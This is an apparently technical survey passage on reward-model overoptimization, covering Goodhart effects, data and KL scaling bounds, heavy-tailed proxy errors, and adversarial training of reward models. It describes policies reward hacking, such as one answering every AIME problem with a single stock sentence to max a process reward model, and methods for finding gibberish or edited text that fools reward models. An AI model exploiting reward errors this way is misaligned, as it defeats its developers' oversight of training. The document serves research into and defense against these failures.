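Length can also make a proxy inaccurate through causal Goodhart. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative, so a policy that learns to write longer answers this way doesn't improve them. On the curves, this would look much like noise.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. They warned that their formulas might break down once models could, so the curves are a poor guide to very capable systems. The term "adversarial Goodhart" is easy to confuse with adversarial examples. The optimizer in the 2021 agenda does not need to intend any manipulation, and most of the failures Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind would count as extremal Goodhart here.

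On this reading, noise makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and failure outside the training distribution mostly accounts for $\beta$. This interpretation fits the shape of the curves, but the experiments didn't separate the causes.

It also suggests that greater robustness should lower $\beta$, because the reward model would make smaller errors on the strange outputs that an optimizer reaches. Gao and colleagues interpreted the decline of $\beta$ in larger reward models as an improvement in robustness. Greater robustness would do less to reduce the shortfall in $\alpha$, because ordinary noise affects ordinary answers too.

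But a smaller $\beta$ only delays the decline. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$ for any $\beta$ above zero, and beyond that point the policy is worse than it was before optimization. The stronger claim of 2022, that a fully robust proxy would be safe to optimize, requires the proxy's error to stay within a fixed limit however far the policy moves. Larger reward models could withstand more optimization, which is valuable, but the measurements give no sign that they were approaching such a limit.

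### How much optimization can the data support?

A developer who has collected a certain number of comparisons would like to know how far to optimize against them. Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They concluded that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

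$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Whichever of $\log M$ and $K$ is smaller sets the limit.

They derived this in a simplified setting. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant. The starting policy picks a relevant response without any information about the rewards, and the optimized policy picks one using the results of $M$ comparisons. The proof that the optimized policy's gain $\Delta$ has an upper bound has two parts.

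One part concerns the KL budget. The starting policy chooses blindly, so the reward of its choice is just a normal draw. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far a new policy can shift the average of such a quantity if its divergence is at most $K$. Here it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, and the ceiling is then $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the early part of the measured curves, where the gold reward grows in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

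The other part concerns the data. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average no more than $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so a policy that picks one of the others gains nothing on average. The most it can do is pick the best of the responses it has information about. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, however large the KL budget. Together, the two parts give

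$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. Their method uses all the comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking. When the labels are noisy, counting each response's wins recovers nearly the same ranking, given enough comparisons.

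More data raises the ceiling slowly. Suppose $p$ is one in a thousand and $M$ is 300,000. The comparisons then involve about 600 relevant responses, and the ceiling is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2. With the smaller dataset, a KL budget above $\log(601)$, or 6.4 nats, would bring no further benefit. In best-of-*n* sampling, that limit corresponds to about 1,600 answers per prompt.

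The theorem limits how much gold reward can rise but doesn't imply that it will fall. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and a response that appears in no comparison gets the average. With such a proxy, expected gold reward equals expected proxy score, so raising one raises the other and overoptimization never happens. Real reward models, however, give confident scores to responses unlike anything in their data, and some of those scores are far too high. A more robust reward model might therefore make gold reward level off instead of falling, but it could not raise that level without more data.

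The simplified world, however, leaves out a real reward model's ability to generalize from one answer to others, which is what makes it useful. All the rewards in the simplified world are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. It was therefore not obvious that the formula would hold for real models.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. For each proxy, they applied best-of-*n* to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

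The peak closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. The fit was only slightly worse when noise reversed about a third of the labels. The relationship also held when the researchers replaced best-of-*n* with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

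The square root is less certain. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the first of these tests, and did very slightly better than the square root when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though the larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. The tests involved no people and no actual reinforcement learning. The main practical lesson is the same with or without the square root. The return on extra comparisons diminishes very quickly, and a developer who multiplies the data by ten should increase the KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

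### Heavy-tailed errors

The proof above assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what a KL penalty can guarantee if extreme errors in the proxy are more common. They wrote the proxy score as the true utility plus an error, which can be heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$, as it does for many financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

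Their central theorem is that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, other policies can have arbitrarily high average scores while their KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. They do this by very occasionally producing extremely high scores. Suppose, for example, that the starting policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least one point, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in a million answers raises the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats.

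When scores have a light tail, aiming for higher scores doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising the average score by one point would take about 1 nat, whether the policy aimed for scores above a thousand or above a million. Such outputs are so rare that making them even slightly common uses up the allowed divergence.

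If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence can't have improved its true utility by much, so nearly all of its enormous score must be error. The score goes to infinity while the utility stays where it started, which is the catastrophe in the title. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the utility, the true utility rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided it has no upper bound.

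These results concern which policies exist, and training might not find the bad ones. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together, which might still allow the utility to rise. They also noted that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. But the problem extends beyond KL divergence. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they found the same contrast between heavy and light tails for a system that accepts any output above a high threshold.

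El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of overoptimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, under which overoptimizing is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues described fits the weak law, since the policy ends up no better than it began. The curves from 2022 show a worse outcome, because their formulas eventually go below zero.

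Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model looked approximately normal. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), though the larger model's scores for such strings were harder to classify. They then searched for high-scoring strings with a method for finding jailbreaks. The best string it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats, more than choosing the best of 60,000 answers would produce, while the average score would rise by less than 0.03.

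This is mildly reassuring, but in theory true quality should keep rising if the errors are light-tailed, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it fell. Kwa and colleagues favoured the explanation that the errors are not independent of true quality. Suppose a proxy is accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre answers that the proxy happened to overrate, even though the errors average out to zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues also allowed that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find such errors in the open models.

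In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. In some runs, they deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. In these runs, under an ordinary KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first, then collapsed as the policy moved further from the reference policy. This transformation is artificial, and the researchers acknowledged that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

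Tails may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and selected answers boldly or cautiously depending on that shape. This worked better than a fixed rule on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

The power transformation leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the altered reward model has the same accuracy on held-out comparisons as the original, and best-of-*n* would choose the same answers with either. The transformation affects only training that uses the size of the scores, which comparisons barely constrain, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues pointed out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 7 points already means that raters will pick the better answer 99.9% of the time, so increasing the difference to 20 points hardly changes the reward model's training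 penalty. Two reward models could therefore agree about every pair of answers even though one is much more dangerous to train against.

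## Are reward-model errors the same thing as adversarial examples?

The case for robust reward models rests on a comparison with image classifiers. If both kinds of network fail in the same way, methods that protect classifiers should also protect reward models. The failures are related, since in both cases an optimizer searches for an input that makes a neural network produce a high number. But the two searches have different targets and limits, so they tend to find different errors.

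### Two searches

An attack on an image classifier is the inner maximization in the formula of Mądry and colleagues, a search for the allowed change to one image that causes the greatest loss. Reinforcement learning starts with a set of prompts and looks for the policy whose answers get the highest average score, within some limit $K$ on its divergence from the starting policy $\rho$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \le K.$$

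(Developers more often charge a price for divergence than fix a budget, but the best policy at any given price is also the best policy for some budget.)

| | Attack on an image classifier | Training a policy on a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the search maximizes | The classifier's error | The reward model's score, which is partly deserved |
| Where it looks | Images close to one original | Any answer the policy can write |
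| What limits it | A maximum change to the pixels | A KL budget or penalty |
| What it uses from the network | Often the gradients | Usually only the scores |
| What a failure looks like | A wrong label on one image | A change in how the policy answers many prompts |

An attacker tries to cause errors, whereas a policy is trained to maximize reward and can exploit errors without being trained to find them, because points the reward model awards by mistake count as much as points earned by writing well. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers accurately and gives the remaining one, a poor answer, a higher score than any good answer. Best-of-16 sampling will pick a poor answer about 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63%, and best-of-5,000 more than 99%.

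A KL budget also restricts the search differently from a limit on pixel changes. A small enough change to the pixels never alters the correct label, but staying within a KL budget doesn't ensure that an answer is good, because the starting policy may well have given a fluent falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

A policy must diverge far from its starting point to produce nonsense reliably. One that always produced the highest-scoring string Kwa and colleagues found by direct search would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from the starting policy. A realistic limit on KL divergence excludes most of what an unrestrained attacker would find, but it allows any bad answer that the starting policy might plausibly have written.

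The difference in the last row of the table affects which errors training finds. An attack only has to work on one image, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a single set of weights for all prompts. It will therefore reinforce a trick that works on thousands of prompts far more often than one that works on a single prompt. Policies are likely to learn broad habits, such as writing longer answers, well before they learn to produce strange strings.

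### How much robustness is enough?

In the calculation behind the stronger claim of 2022, the highest-scoring output is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one if no reachable output's score is off by more than $\epsilon$. This condition is stricter than necessary.

Let $H(x)$ be the human judgement of an output and $R(x)$ its score. Let $\hat{x}$ be the output with the highest score and $x^*$ the output that people would judge best. Suppose that $R$ overrates $\hat{x}$ by at most $a$ and underrates $x^*$ by at most $b$. Then

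$$H(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; R(\hat{x}) - a \;\ge\; R(x^*) - a \;\ge\; H(x^*) - a - b.$$

Setting both $a$ and $b$ to $\epsilon$ gives the original result. But this proof uses the errors on only two outputs. It makes no difference if the reward model underrates bad outputs, or overrates some of them without giving any of them the highest score.

An output that is $g$ points worse than the best can win only if the amount the reward model overrates it, plus the amount it underrates the best output, is at least $g$. Suppose the best output is worth 10 and scores 9.5. An output worth 2 can be overrated by 7 points and still lose. An output worth 9 wins if it is overrated by 0.6, but it is only one point worse than the best. A reward model can therefore be much less accurate about terrible outputs than about good ones. The same argument works with any good output in place of the best output $x^*$, so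 the reward model can underrate nearly all good outputs as long as it scores one of them highly.

A trained policy gives many different answers, so for a policy the errors that matter are averages. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the highest average score within the KL budget, and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest average human judgement. The same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[H] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[H] - a - b,$$

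where $a$ is now the average overestimate of the answers that $\hat{\pi}$ gives and $b$ is the average underestimate of the answers that $\pi^*$ gives. If a policy gives some answer once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model overrates it by 50 points, this adds only 0.005 to $a$.

Adversarial robustness, as researchers define it for images, limits a model's error on the worst input. When a policy has a KL budget, limiting the reward model's average error on the answers of each policy within that budget is enough. This is still demanding, because developers can't check it on the starting policy's answers and don't know in advance which policy training will produce.

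### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Reward models have adversarial examples in the original sense. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce meaningless text that reward models score highly. The attack used only the reward models' scores, not their weights or gradients. They removed the KL penalty and designed the search to move away from natural language.

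They attacked two open reward models from the Skywork series, one built on the language model Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight attack responses with an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5. The success rates in the table are the percentages of attack responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

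| Reward model | GPT-5's average score | Random tokens | First version of the attack | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-based | 17.5 | −3.4 (0% success) | 33.6 (97.6%) | 43.8 (100%) |
| Qwen-based | 8.1 | −7.9 (1%) | 16.9 (97.9%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's response was repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

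Szegedy and colleagues had found that an image classifier is fairly robust to random noise but fails on much smaller changes chosen by an optimizer. Likewise, these reward models gave random tokens very low scores, and only a search found nonsense that scored highly. High scores could also depend on seemingly arbitrary details. When Zhang and colleagues cut the first version's responses to the Llama-based model from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7.

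But the experiment gives little evidence about how often ordinary training finds such text. A policy trained with a normal KL penalty starts from fluent language and is penalized heavily for moving away from it. The attack shows that the errors exist and that an unconstrained search can find them using only scores.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller changes, which are more like invisible changes to pixels. They took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench, in which one answer is known to be better, and altered them in 28 ways that should not affect which is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation marks. A reward model that scored answers on their quality would nearly always rank each pair the same way after the change.

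All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance. The more misleading changes, such as labelling each line of the better program "bad" and each line of the worse one "good", usually did the most damage, but natural changes like paraphrasing also caused large drops. Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand without tuning them to any reward model, and expected tuned changes to do more harm. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later reproduced the benchmark and also reported large drops after minor edits.

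But one of these failures doesn't look much like an adversarial example. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the incorrect one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. They had suspected that reward models were biased towards the usual formats. If so, the failure reflects an ordinary bias that could be exposed without a search.

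### Maximizing the score of a robust classifier

The 2022 claim that a robust proxy can "impel" an optimizer to do the right thing has a precedent in image research. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues started with a blurry random image that roughly matched the colours and layout of a class, such as dogs, and changed its pixels to raise a classifier's score for that class. Tiny, meaningless changes are enough to raise an ordinary classifier's score. With the adversarially trained classifier they used, the changes produced a recognizable picture of the class.

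Their explanation was that adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on features that people can't see. An optimizer then has to change things that people can see, such as fur or stripes, to raise the classifier's score. The classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary test photographs correctly, far fewer than the best classifiers of the time, but it was much better to optimize against. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found a similar benefit in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A robust classifier guided them to better pictures than an ordinary one did.

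This is probably the most encouraging evidence for robust proxies, but two details in the 2019 paper are reasons for caution. The first is how Santurkar and colleagues measured quality. Their pictures beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator, by 259 to 233 on the Inception Score, which uses another neural network to judge whether images are clearly recognizable. But they did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). The researchers explained that their pictures were essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. So the Inception Score was itself a proxy, and optimizing the pictures against one network had probably inflated it.

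The other detail appears in a footnote. When the researchers trained one kind of robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and then used it to turn one animal into the other, the optimizer changed the background instead of the animal. Horses and zebras tend to appear in different surroundings, and the classifier had learned this. The background was a large, visible feature that did predict the label, and the classifier's robustness to small changes had no effect on which visible feature it relied on.

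### Learned shortcuts

Reward models can rely on features that merely correlate with quality, much as an image classifier can rely on the background to recognize a zebra. The best-known example is length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on three sets of comparisons, WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 during training.

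"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing answers within each band from before and after training. If the policy had learned to write better answers, scores should have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the gain, and nearly all the rest came from moving to longer answers. Improvement within bands accounted for 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

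Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the length formula did slightly better, with 64% against 63%. AI judges made these comparisons and may have favoured long answers themselves, so the results don't prove that length is all people want, but they do suggest that the policies learned little besides length from the reward models.

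The training data showed only a mild preference for length. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. *RRM* (2024) found about 60% in another training set. Yet the correlation between length and the WebGPT reward model's scores was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues attributed this exaggeration to how the reward models learned. Most comparisons were too hard for the models, and their confidence on these stayed near zero. They mostly learned comparisons that the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, it was usually because they had relied on length.

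Length is one of several such shortcuts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible, then asked people and preference models which version was better. The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's.

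Some of these shortcuts can also be traced to the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. However, the reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, so here they may simply have learned what people like. Language models acting as judges chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time.

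Shortcuts are easier to find than adversarial examples. A developer can discover a length bias by plotting scores against lengths for ordinary answers, without using an optimizer to search a tiny region of the input space. A developer who knows about a shortcut can also try to correct it. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), some recent reward models have been trained to remove their length bias.

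Optimization makes both reward-model errors and adversarial examples worse. A policy that pushes a shortcut beyond anything in the training data produces the extremal Goodhart effect, which Gao and colleagues considered the main cause of the fall in gold reward.

### Which errors does training find?

Tests of the same reward model under different kinds of search show that the two pictures are only loosely connected. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) ran three such tests on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The first test reworded solutions without changing the mathematics. The second used gradients to find strings of tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. The third used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to maximize the scores on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics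 contest.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the Qwen family passed the first two tests, so it looked fairly robust by the usual adversarial standards. Rewording changed its scores by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gradient search failed to raise its scores for flawed solutions. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained the policy against it, the reward reached the maximum within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

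This reward model checks for wrong steps, and the sentence contains none. Arguably, it scored the answer correctly by its own standard, which was the wrong standard for training. Making it less sensitive to small changes in the text would not have helped.

A smaller reward model, from the Skywork family, failed differently. The gradient search raised its average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 with 100 added tokens, and the same tokens also raised scores on problems the search had not used. Reinforcement learning raised its scores too, but accuracy never got above about 4%. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to unseen problems, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. They attributed 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most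 of it.

The test was harsh because a policy this small had little chance of learning to solve AIME problems. Exploiting a flaw in the reward model was almost the only way to raise its score. Still, the policy found flaws in both reward models without any instruction to attack them.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the same Llama-based Skywork reward model that gave nonsense 43.8 points. They trained it in the ordinary way, with a KL penalty, and after 600 steps the policy was as accurate on factual questions as before and no more confident. The reward model had adversarial examples, but the policy evidently didn't reach them in this training run.

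When the researchers added a penalty for length, the answers got shorter, as intended, but the policy began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that shortcuts are correlated with one another, so when developers block one, optimization shifts to another.

How much of overoptimization does each picture explain, then? No experiment has divided the fall in gold reward between them. Singhal and colleagues divided the gain in proxy score, and length accounted for between 47% and 98% of it. The best-of-*n* curves of 2022 stop at about 10 nats, which is far too little to reach strings like the one Kwa and colleagues found. Most of the overoptimization that researchers have measured under ordinary conditions is therefore probably due to noise and to shortcuts that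 the policy has pushed too far. Adversarial examples in the narrow sense seem to explain little of it. Their share should grow as developers loosen the KL limit or optimize for longer, and it may be close to the whole when nothing limits the search. (A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model, the adversarial Goodhart effect, would fit neither picture, and these experiments don't test for it.)

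If the agenda's comparison means only that optimizers find errors that ordinary tests miss, it also covers shortcuts. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reaches the same conclusion without mentioning attackers. It treats reward hacking as decision-making with an inaccurate statistical model, and warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results once a policy optimizes the score.

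Lamparth and colleagues proved a stronger version of this warning. Suppose a developer tries to remove a bias from a reward model, then tests it on a fixed set of answers. The change may have worked, shifted the problem to another bias, or overshot and made the policy worse. Because the optimized policy will write different answers from those in the set, all three outcomes can produce identical test results, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer tested. Of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two policies against the altered reward model and measuring several biases in what they write. Testing image classifiers against attacks calls for much the same procedure, with a new search for attacks after every change to the network.

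## Can adversarial training produce a robust reward model?

Adversarial training makes the search for new attacks part of training. For a reward model, each round has four steps:

1. Train an attacker, usually another language model, to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly.
2. Pair each of these answers with an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and label the acceptable one as better.
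3. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons and the new pairs.
4. Train a new attacker against the retrained model, and repeat until attackers stop succeeding.

Retraining treats the new pairs like any other comparison. If a bad answer scores 4 and an acceptable one scores 1, the penalty is about 3.05. Once the acceptable answer scores 3 points higher than the bad one, the penalty falls to about 0.05.

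Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, express the aim of this loop as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\hat R} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \big| V_\pi(R) - V_\pi(\hat R) \big|.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the reward model, $R$ is the true reward, and $V_\pi$ is the average reward of the answers that policy $\pi$ gives. The attacker searches a set of policies $\Pi$ for the one whose average reward $\hat R$ gets most wrong, and training minimizes that error. If the largest remaining error is $\epsilon$, the policy that scores highest on average under $\hat R$ has a true average reward at most $2\epsilon$ below that of the best policy in $\Pi$, by the same argument as before. So a solution with a small $\epsilon$ would meet the goal of the 2021 agenda.

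The formula resembles the one Mądry and colleagues used for images, but it contains the true reward, which nobody can compute. In their setting, an altered image keeps the label of the original. An attacker that can write any text has no original to take a label from, so the judgment that an answer is bad has to come from another source. That judgment is used both to determine whether the attack succeeded and to correct the reward model, so any mistake in it is trained into the new model.

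People could give the verdicts. Dann and colleagues point out that developers who keep collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers are already running a version of the adversarial training loop, with the policy as the attacker. But the policy is an inefficient attacker, because ordinary training rewards it for high scores whether or not it deserves them, and human labels are expensive. Four recent attempts each replaced people with a cheaper source of verdicts.

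### What does the min-max problem guarantee?

Dann and colleagues proved their results for learned simulators, in which a robot or game-playing agent practises before it acts in the real world. They extended the framework to reward models by analogy, since the agent exploits errors in the simulator much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

One of their theorems concerns convergence. It describes a game between a player that improves the model and a player that chooses which data to test it on. A player's regret is how much worse it has done over $T$ rounds than the best single choice in hindsight. The theorem says that the players' average choices come within

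$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{model}} + \mathrm{Regret}_{\text{data}}}{T}$$

of an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing. If both regrets grow with the square root of $T$, a hundred times as many rounds shrink the gap tenfold. But an equilibrium only means that no other available model would do better in the worst case. If every network of a given size makes large errors somewhere, the best of them does too. The proof also needs a payoff with a convenient mathematical shape, which neural networks lack as functions of their weights.

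The other important result concerns coverage. In its simplest form, for single answers, suppose that no policy in $\Pi$ gives any answer more than $\kappa$ times as often as it appears in the reward model's training data $d$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|R(y)-\hat R(y)\big| \;\le\; \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big|R(y)-\hat R(y)\big|,$$

because each answer counts at most $\kappa$ times as much in the left-hand average as in the right-hand one.

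With best-of-*n* sampling, this guarantee weakens in proportion to *n*. An answer can win only if it is among the *n* samples, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance of drawing it once. So if the training data came from the starting policy, $\kappa$ is at most *n*. A reward model with an average error of 0.1 points on its training data then has an average error of at most 1.6 points on the answers chosen by best-of-16. For best-of-1,000 the limit is 100 points, which is too loose to be useful. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that never appear in the training data, and then there is no guarantee.

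Adversarial training can be seen as a way to lower $\kappa$ by adding data from the places that attackers reach. The guarantee then extends only to policies that resemble the attackers. Dann and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, not on language models.

### A second reward model as the judge

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model to decide which answers were bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the attacker by reinforcement learning to maximize

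$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the score from the other one. The answer must also score higher on $R_1$ than ordinary answers to the same prompt do on average. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda$ at 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other model earns the attacker 21 points, while an answer that scores 3 and 0 earns only 3. The attacker therefore looks mainly for answers that the second model considers terrible.

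A low score from another reward model doesn't prove that an answer is bad. To test how well disagreement between reward models predicts quality, Bukharin and colleagues trained two of them on labels from a gold model and measured the correlation between their disagreement and the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement gave almost no information about their quality. For the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70.

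The attacker, which started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was far more effective than ordinary overoptimization. By a strict definition, an answer succeeded if it scored above average on the target and almost two standard deviations below average on the gold model. On test prompts, the attacker succeeded every time, while a policy trained for three times the length that gave the best quality succeeded 1.3% of the time. The policy's rate was low because many of its answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

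The researchers then attacked three leading public reward models and asked four annotators to judge the results. The annotators confirmed 100% of the attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The models had different weaknesses, and attacks on one mostly failed on the others. Language models acting as judges were less consistent than the annotators. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with the annotators' 83%. AI judges also measured many of the gains described below.

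Bukharin and colleagues built new 8-billion-parameter reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, each with an ordinary answer marked as the better one, and retrained from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. In tests with a gold model, policies trained against the resulting reward model peaked at a slightly higher quality and then lost much less of it than usual. In tests with human preference data, judged by two language models and a separate reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Most of the benefit came from delaying the decline in quality, as Gao and colleagues had also found with larger reward models.

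The method can't find errors that both reward models share. If both overrate jargon, an attacker that uses jargon also raises $R_2$ and loses points for it. This is a serious gap, because reward models trained on similar data tend to learn similar shortcuts, and shortcuts probably cause most ordinary overoptimization. Still, policies trained against Adv-RM's models showed little of the usual growth in length, so the method may help with some shortcuts. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspected that the attacks were too alike and the reward model was overfitting to them.

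### Labels that follow from an edit

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided the need for a judge by going back to small changes. They studied reward models together with the models that rank search results, since both give scores to texts. Their rule was that a damaged text should never outscore the original. If $y'$ is a damaged version of $y$, training adds the penalty

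$$\max\big(0,\; R(x,y') - R(x,y)\big)^2.$$

An edit that raises the score by 2 points costs 4, and an edit that lowers the score costs nothing.

Their combined method damages texts by introducing typos, swapping words, using the network's gradients to replace tokens, and inserting unrelated sentences. It also makes small changes directly to the numbers that represent each token in the network, as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. It makes each change in a single step to limit the computation needed for training.

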